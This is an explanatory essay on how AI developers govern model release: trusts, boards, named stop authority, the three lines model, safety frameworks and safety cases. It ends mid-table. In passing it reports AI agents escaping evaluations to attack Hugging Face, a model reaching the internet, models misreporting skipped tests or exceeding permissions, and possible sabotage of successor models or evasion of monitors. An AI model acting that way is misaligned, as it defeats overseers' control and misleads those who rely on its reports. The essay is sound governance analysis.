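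Neither special share frees the directors from the company's financial commitments. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months. Whoever elected the board, a much longer delay would be hard to reconcile with spending plans based on rapid growth.

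Anthropic's staff also have a lot to lose. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most of the rest within 180 days. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they would probably face employees worried about the share price, as OpenAI's board did, and six other founders who still controlled the general votes. The trust makes it difficult for shareholders to remove a cautious board, but it doesn't stop staff from leaving, so Israel's assurance that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic is hard to accept.

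### Who can override the trust

A trust that elects most of the board provides little protection if the people it is supposed to restrain can abolish it. In 2024, well before the listing, the critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported a similar concern in June 2026, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement.

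The company's charter before the listing looked more protective. loops found no clause in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops therefore presumed that any way of dissolving the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited the trustees' choice of directors.

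The listing changed the share classes and therefore who might override the trust. The newsletter thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The employees' Class E votes are roughly proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Libnanews' summary of the final prospectus confirms that the conditions for amending the Class T arrangement are separate from the rules that end the founders' share, but it does not give the majorities required.

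In all these accounts the trust's power is limited, but they differ on who can take that power away, which affects what the trust can protect against. If investors could end the trust, it would be weakest when it cost them money, which is when Anthropic would need it most. If the founders and employees can end it, the trust may still protect the company from outside investors, but it can't reliably restrain the founders. Four founders who wanted to release a model over the trust's objections would have to persuade enough employees, many of whom would gain from the release.

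An override may be worth having, because trustees can also be wrong, lose interest, or come under the influence of a government or a competitor. Without one, nobody could remove them, because they choose their own successors. A sensible override would be slow, public and out of reach of any one group with money at stake. It might require both a large majority of shareholders and the agreement of an outside body. An outsider judging such a trust should read the clause on amendments first, since it determines how far the other clauses can be relied on.

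### What would make an overseer independent

Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to leave posts up or take them down, have proposed a more demanding standard. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos argue that an overseer must be independent, with the power to make decisions that bind the company and to get a public answer to its recommendations. They say the overseer must also control its own membership, and the company must not be able to withdraw the overseer's funding or punish members for unwelcome decisions. Members should also come from different regions and cultures.

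Yoshino and Lemos add that the overseer should apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law. It should also publish its decisions and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can criticise them and later decisions can build on them.

The trust meets some of these conditions. Trustees choose their successors, and they can replace directors without asking the company. But Yoshino and Lemos object that it works in "near-total opacity". When they wrote in July 2026, the trust's governing agreement was not public, trustees served terms of only one year, and few people understood shareholders' powers to override the trust. Trustees who need their colleagues' votes every year are less free to disagree with them. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

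The trust also applies a loose standard. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Trustees could cite that purpose to justify either releasing a powerful model, because it may help cure diseases, or withholding it, because it may help somebody make a weapon. Unless the trustees published their reasons, outsiders could not tell how they had weighed the two. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models contains more specific principles, but Yoshino and Lemos, citing their colleague Suzanne Nossel, note that it has no enforcement mechanism.

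They belong to the Oversight Board, the institution they are recommending. They report that it has issued more than 200 decisions, and that Meta has had to follow its orders to restore or remove posts. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. These figures show that a company can operate under binding outside decisions, but not how much the decisions cost Meta. A company might accept hundreds of rulings on single posts more readily than one ruling that stopped its most profitable product.

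The timing differs too. Meta can restore a post weeks after removing it, and the harm from the delay is usually limited. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, and an agent can do damage within hours. An Oversight Board for AI would need to see evidence before a release and have enough technical staff to question that evidence. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ but think the structural principles still apply.

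Meta's Oversight Board can decide individual cases, but it has no say in who runs the company. A developer could combine a similar body with a trust like Anthropic's, which publishes no rulings on individual cases but can change who runs the company. The body, made up of outsiders, would have the right to decide a short list of questions, such as whether a model above a certain capability may be made available outside the company. The trust would replace directors who ignored those decisions.

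### Whether one careful developer can protect everyone

Even if a developer had a perfect control structure, its rivals could still harm people. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*, presents an economic model in which funders who care about more than profit cannot prevent that harm by backing a developer of their own.

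The model rests on generous assumptions: the risks of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders are willing to pay for them even if this does not maximise profits. These funders set up an organisation to develop safe AGI, but ordinary firms can still develop unrestricted products, which may do more harm. The organisation can reduce the use of those products only by competing with them once they exist, which is prohibitively expensive.

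A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the cost arises. Suppose a rival's unrestricted product is worth $100 a month to a customer, while a safe one, which refuses some tasks, is worth $70. Each costs $20 a month to run. The rival has already spent its development money, so in a price war it will keep selling as long as it receives about $20. At that price, its customer is $80 a month better off. To match that, the safe developer has to pay the customer $10 a month to take its product and also cover the $20 running cost. It loses $30 a month on each customer, the same amount that the restrictions took off the product's value. With ten million customers, it loses $3.6 billion a year for as long as the rival stays in the market.

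The funders would mainly hope that the threat of a price war deters rivals from developing unrestricted products. But a rival can also work out how expensive a price war would be for the funders, and if it expects them to give up, it will develop its product anyway.

A critic gains little by rejecting the generous assumptions, because the funders' position is worse if, for example, safe AGI is impossible. A more promising objection is that customers may not prefer unrestricted products. A bank may pay extra for an agent that refuses to exceed its instructions, because the bank is accountable for what the agent does. If the safe product in the example were worth $110 to the customer, the safe developer could win the price war and make money. Anthropic's revenue gives this objection some support, since the company advertises its caution and has many customers. But this doesn't show that the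 caution attracted them, and criminals and careless firms will still want a product with fewer restrictions.

The other weak point is the assumption that funders can exert influence only by competing. They could also lobby for laws that ban unrestricted products or make sellers pay for the damage these products cause. In the example, a firm that expected to pay $30 a month per customer in damages would lose its price advantage. Developers could agree to slow down, if competition law allowed it and each could check that the others complied.

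Anthropic's plans fit the model fairly well. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Partly to keep computing power for research and safety, it has given up some business, such as image and video generation, which customers can buy elsewhere.

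The model deals with harm from other firms' products, so it is not a reason to neglect control within a single developer. A board that stops its company from releasing a dangerous AI model prevents the damage that release would have done, at least until somebody else builds a similar one. The delay may be worthwhile if others use it to fix vulnerable software or pass a law.

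## Giving named people the authority to stop

A board can hold back a dangerous model only if somebody tells it about the danger in time. Directors meet a few times a year, while training continues overnight, so a developer also needs people closer to the work who can order a halt themselves.

Suppose a safety researcher discovers on a Friday night that a model in training has found a way onto the internet. If she can only recommend a halt, she writes to the research lead, who may be asleep or may disagree, and the model keeps running until someone with more authority acts. With the authority to order a halt, she can stop the model at once, and it stays stopped during any dispute while the research lead argues for restarting it.

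*Who can say no?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines institutional control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. These people must also answer for it if they fail to act. The power to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. The paper distinguishes institutional control from technical control, the practical ability to monitor a system or shut it down. A shutdown switch doesn't help if the person in charge of it doesn't know what the agents are doing, or expects to lose her job for using it.

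An organisation can meet part of this definition and still lack control. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, but they did not understand the wider significance of this traffic until an audit in July. The Swiss financial regulator, by contrast, had broad powers and had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

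Asked who can stop a release, a developer can easily reply with a description of its review process. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it contained:

1. a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title is not enough;
2. the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
3. a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
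4. a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

They warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A company may stop often because it is vigilant or because its work is poor. They learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, because those changes can make a stop unnecessary.

The demand for a named person is the most debatable of the four. Companies use committees partly because one person can be wrong, and a person who expects blame for every accident will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They would therefore judge the named person on whether he disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on the result. Three of them work on tools for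 reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They concede that the theories they cite do not show that their measures will work.

### The three lines model at an AI developer

Whoever holds the stop authority needs reliable information, and the people who want to release the model hold most of it. Banks have long dealt with this problem through the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who take the risk, those who oversee it and independent internal auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would do each job at an AI developer. Under this scheme, a concern might start with a team noticing that its new model sometimes claims to have run tests that it skipped.

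The team belongs to the first line, which consists of the people who build and sell the product. Research leads or product managers are responsible for the risks of their own projects, and an executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, is responsible for the risks of all the projects. People in the first line see the most, including the training data, the failed runs and the odd results that nobody has written up. They can rerun the tests, retrain the model or restrict access to it, and they report to the board on how much risk remains. But they are not independent, because their success depends on shipping the model, and this gives a research lead under pressure a strong reason to call the skipped tests a minor fault.

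The second line is mainly the risk team and the lawyers. They help the researchers and challenge them, for instance by asking whether anyone looked for the same fault in other tasks. Much of their information comes from the researchers' reports and from indicators such as the number of incidents. The chief risk officer, who leads the risk team, reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Risk staff lose their independence gradually. They adopt the attitudes of the people they work beside, who are paid to take risks, or they lack the technical skill to dispute an explanation. They may not realise that they see only what the researchers choose to show them.

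Internal auditors form the third line. They are employees, but they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and take no part in building the model. They check whether the company's way of judging the skipped tests can be trusted. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that they interview staff, read the documents and attend the meetings where researchers discuss test results. The head of internal audit then tells the directors how far to trust the risk estimate they get from the chief risk officer. Non-executive directors need this second opinion because they work part-time and otherwise depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

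Senior managers can still capture internal auditors through informal influence. Auditors in other industries have sometimes sided with the managers they were supposed to check, or arrived too late to change anything. Few people are trained in both auditing and AI, so an auditor may have to ask the researchers what their results mean. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical choices such as how much technical information auditors should see, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should report. Outsiders may be more independent, but giving them access increases the risk that the company's secrets will leak. If a company releases several models a year, an annual audit would miss some of them entirely.

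The three lines model does not give the risk team or the auditors authority to stop a release. Schuett even places lawyers in the second line only if they have no decision-making power. Unless the company adds this authority, the managers who want to release an AI model decide whether to go ahead, and everyone else advises them or informs the board. A company could give its chief risk officer a veto, as Schneider and colleagues imagined for an AI risk manager. Giving the veto to internal auditors would be unwise because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

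Despite the model's popularity, there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though the sample was small and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Critics also argue that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really in charge. Naming one person responsible for each decision to stop would partly answer that criticism.

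### Who can stop a release at three developers

Schuett thought, based on public information, that no frontier developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. The largest developers have since given their boards more to do, but staff and executives still make most release decisions.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
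| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | OpenAI's leadership | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer together | A majority of the board; the trust can replace the directors it elects |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff who prepare the response plan | Under the 2025 framework, internal councils approve the plan | Alphabet, as the owner |

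Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Its recommendations range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can accept or reject them, so the group has no authority to stop a release. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not name the group's members. Under the 2023 version, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the members for a year at a time and could override them, and the board could overrule him.

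The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, although accounts differ on how much. In September 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that OpenAI was making it an independent committee with authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair, and Sam Altman was no longer a member. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, credits the committee with the final say on releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

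The difference between these versions matters most when the committee does nothing. If the committee is too busy or badly informed to act, a release that needs its approval is delayed, but the release goes ahead if the committee may only intervene. OpenAI could settle which version applies in its next framework, which it was already writing in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

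In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and this committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He will probably ask harder questions than most directors, but if the committee decides by majority, he cannot stop a release without persuading other members.

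Before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as their model for how someone inside an organisation should be able to say no. The rule works for rockets because the stations broadly agree on what a fault looks like. On a committee whose members disagree about AI itself, one person could block every release. A workable compromise would let any member order a short stop, perhaps of two days, and require a majority to extend it.

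The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" to decide together whether to proceed, which gave each a veto, at least on paper. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic gave the officer's post that year to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but in the three lines model a head of research belongs to the first line, which does the work the officer may have to halt.

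Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report carried by KSL named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are two of seven directors, so they cannot halt a release on their own unless the board has given the committee that power. The same report describes an exemption that lets Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sit on the committee that handles board nominations, so she can influence the choice of some of the directors who will supervise her.

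Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Schuett described its Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles, a narrower job than managing all of its risks. Under DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as this council and a separate AGI Safety Council approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning level. This gives them a real decision, but it doesn't assign that decision to a named person, because any of several bodies could approve the plan. Executives and directors at Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, can overrule any of them.

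### Stopping within the hour

Boards and councils are too slow for the Friday-night researcher. OpenAI has more specific rules for her situation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Automated monitors watch the models' activity, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

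This rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. But its wording gives the duty to three teams, so at night each could wait for another to act. A rota with one named person for each shift would easily solve that.

Since November 2026, carrying out the order takes much less time than deciding to give it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room stops a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. If the monitoring works as planned, the longest wait looks roughly like this:

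30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to stop ≈ 1 hour

An hour may be enough time to intervene. OpenAI replayed the records of the summer's attack on the software company Hugging Face through its new monitors, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. But OpenAI built these monitors after studying that attack, so we can't tell much from the replay about how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

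A real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The figures are the company's own, but its account satisfies more of the four tests than most corporate statements do. It includes dates, numbers and an example of somebody using the authority to stop, although it omits the name of the person who ordered the halt.

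### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to a structure much like the three lines model. Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
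2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which is what Schuett wanted from internal audit. The companies' leaders also signed it publicly, so an employee who asks for an internal audit team can now cite her employer's promise.

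However, the accord contains no standard for an auditor's independence or qualifications, no testing methods and no duty to publish results, according to National Law Review. It also does not settle how the board committee should work or what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. No agency supervises the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

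The accord's main gap on stop authority is that it commits companies to fixing problems without giving anyone the power to hold a release until the problems are fixed. A company could release a model with a known fault, repair it a month later and claim to have kept its word. The second layer is also ambiguous. If the internal team reports only to the head of research, it is another part of management. It becomes an internal audit function only if the board committee appoints its leader and protects that person from dismissal. The signatories left room to turn the commitments into law later. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could start by deciding who may order a stop.

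### A decision record, filled in well and emptily

A stop authority is easier to judge if decisions are recorded in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that people write a record of every consequential decision before they act. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would receive the full record. The public would get a summary that names the decision's owner but not the challengers, so that junior staff could object safely.

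In the following example, which uses invented names and figures, a developer wants to release an agent to work in customers' email and accounting software. In January, the developer set a limit that the agent may exceed its instructions in no more than 0.5% of test tasks. Choosing such limits is a matter for safety frameworks.

| Part of the record | Filled in well | Filled in emptily |
|---|---|---|
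| Evidence | Priya Nair's team ran 2,000 tasks by 2 March. In 26 of them (1.3%), the agent contacted someone without permission. The team did not test tasks longer than a day. | Extensive testing confirmed that the model meets our high standards. |
| Challenge | On 3 March, Jonas Falk of the risk team objected that 1.3% exceeds the limit and asked for a delay. | Teams across the company gave valuable feedback. |
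| Decision | On 10 March, chief technology officer Mei Tan refused a public release. She approved a trial with 50 customers, with outgoing email switched off. | The release committee approved the launch. |
| Reversibility | Staff rehearsed a shutdown on 6 March, and it took 14 minutes. Nobody can recall an email, which is why the agent may not send any. | We can roll back the model if necessary. |
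| Outcome | By 10 April, customers had run 40,000 tasks. The agent tried to contact someone without permission in 480 (1.2%), and the email block stopped every attempt. The public release remains on hold. | The launch went well, and we continue to monitor the model. |

An auditor can check the left-hand record for errors by counting the 26 failures, asking Falk whether he objected on 3 March, and timing a repeat of the shutdown. She can also see that the challenge changed the decision a week before the trial began. The company could have written most of the right-hand record before testing the agent. If the agent later emptied a customer's account, that record would not help anyone find out who had known about the risk.

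A full record can still mislead. Staff might write down an objection only after the decision, so that the company appears to have listened. Tan's superiors might also ignore the record, in which case having her name on it changes nothing. Small earlier decisions can affect later ones too. If somebody had classified half of the 26 failures as harmless in February, the agent's measured task failure rate would have been only 0.65%, and Falk might have found it much harder to win the argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want companies to record earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

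OpenAI's public account of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two columns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, named specific faults, such as the model exceeding its permissions. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also acknowledged a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its scope may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. This account is more informative than "our high standards", but it omits how often the model overstepped, what limit it missed, who made the decision and whether anyone argued for release.

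### How a check can weaken without anyone abolishing it

A company can weaken the people who might say no while keeping every committee and job title. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that OpenAI's safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that Jain replaced him temporarily. The safety department now reported to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, who leads research, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

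The second change is in dispute. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share listing.

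OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, which then admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

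The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters because some dangers combine several risks. In an example from the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist and a specialist in autonomous behaviour might each find the model acceptable. Constantin concludes that no single team now considers all the risks together, though on OpenAI's account Jain presumably does.

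Chen's argument for the merger is reasonable, because a safety engineer who hears about a problem in the design stage can prevent it, while a separate department may learn of it a week before launch. But the merger also puts people who are supposed to challenge the researchers under an executive responsible for research, the loss of independence that critics of the three lines model describe. OpenAI could have both early involvement and independence if Jain wrote the combined assessment of each model and had the authority to take it to the board's committee without Glaese's consent, which matters more than whether "team" is still the right word.

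Other warning signs are easier to miss. 凤凰网 reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. That is weak evidence, since a committee chair may be forceful in private. A more serious sign came in October, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal by OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, fewer warnings will reach the people with authority to stop a model, and the company may wrongly take the lack of warnings as evidence of safety.

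## Setting conditions for training, internal use and release

A developer depends less on staff speaking up if it has decided in advance which results will stop a model's training, internal use or release. Developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy involve roughly the same steps: name a hazard, set a threshold, test whether a model has reached it, require safeguards, decide whether to go ahead, and review the decision.

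### One threshold, from hazard to review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. For automated research, the six steps look like this:

1. Hazard. AI systems that do the work of large teams of top researchers could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other hazards sooner.
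2. Threshold. Either of two findings is enough. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.
3. Test. There is no fixed exam. Staff gather capability tests, behavioural tests and other evidence, and argue from these whether a model has crossed the threshold.
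4. Safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' tendencies.
5. Decision. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.
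6. Review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and goes back over earlier decisions in it. Once a model has crossed this threshold, an outside reviewer must also assess the report if the public version leaves out important information.

"Doubled in speed" here means that developers make two years' progress in one. If in a normal year they use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

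Even with this definition, the threshold is open to dispute. In July, Anthropic specified that the speed test is not met if AI tools greatly accelerate research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. Anthropic reasoned that the overall trend might then continue. But if the shortage ended, progress could speed up very quickly, and this half of the threshold would have given Anthropic no warning.

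The policy defines safeguards even more loosely. Earlier versions listed controls for each level of danger, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For automated research, the argument should cover even theft by a hostile state and misuse by the developer's chief executive. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if other developers do not.

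### Training, internal use and release

A developer makes at least three separate decisions about a model: whether to start or continue training it, whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review between stages. During training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It keeps frontier models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Staff who use a model for practical work have to give it more access, so OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour.

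OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made the release decision much more important. It distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open up new ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, but only those with Critical capability also need them during development.

A check at release comes too late for a model that can already act during internal testing and use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations and were not serving customers. Staff use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring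 and then restored limited access.

A model that writes code for an AI developer can affect the developer's next model. Anthropic's policy covers the possibility of such a model manipulating its successor's training or the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. If that happened, good test results before release would be weak evidence of the successor's safety.

Published rules still treat internal use less strictly than release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, applies to internal deployment only "in some cases". Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, so staff might use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company learns of the danger.

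A developer also has to keep testing a model after releasing it. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that users can make a model more capable without retraining it, by connecting it to better tools, letting it compute for longer or combining it with secret data. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A developer can estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, but it has to repeat the estimate as tools improve.

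### How much the frameworks commit developers to

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings, and weighted the criteria within each heading by their own judgement of importance. A developer scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

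Anthropic's overall score, for example, is the average of its four results:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
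| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This strongly counters companies' claims that better frameworks are impractical, since at least one developer has already made each of these commitments. But no developer commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Many reserve the right to decide later on important steps such as pausing, without making clear who has the final say.

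The scores measure written promises, which may differ from what a company does. xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual model card. A developer can also score well for having a threshold even if it is far too high. Assessors who look at different evidence get different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

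Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company has issued five versions since. On the same criteria, version 3.4 would probably score higher for governance, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. It would probably score lower for safeguards specified in advance and for the commitment to pause. OpenAI's new governance framework adds to its Preparedness Framework without replacing it.

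### Safety cases, and what would refute one

A developer can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether it has added enough. Other safety-critical industries make that judgement with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Developers can rely less on the first argument as models become more capable.

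In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before starting frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The people leading the run would be accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, even if each on-call team was waiting for another to act.

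OpenAI also wants staff to record their dissent in "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI regards a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, the company said it had begun to use safety cases.

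The following example, with invented figures, argues that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Attack teams tried for two weeks and failed | A single way out, even one caused by a configuration error |
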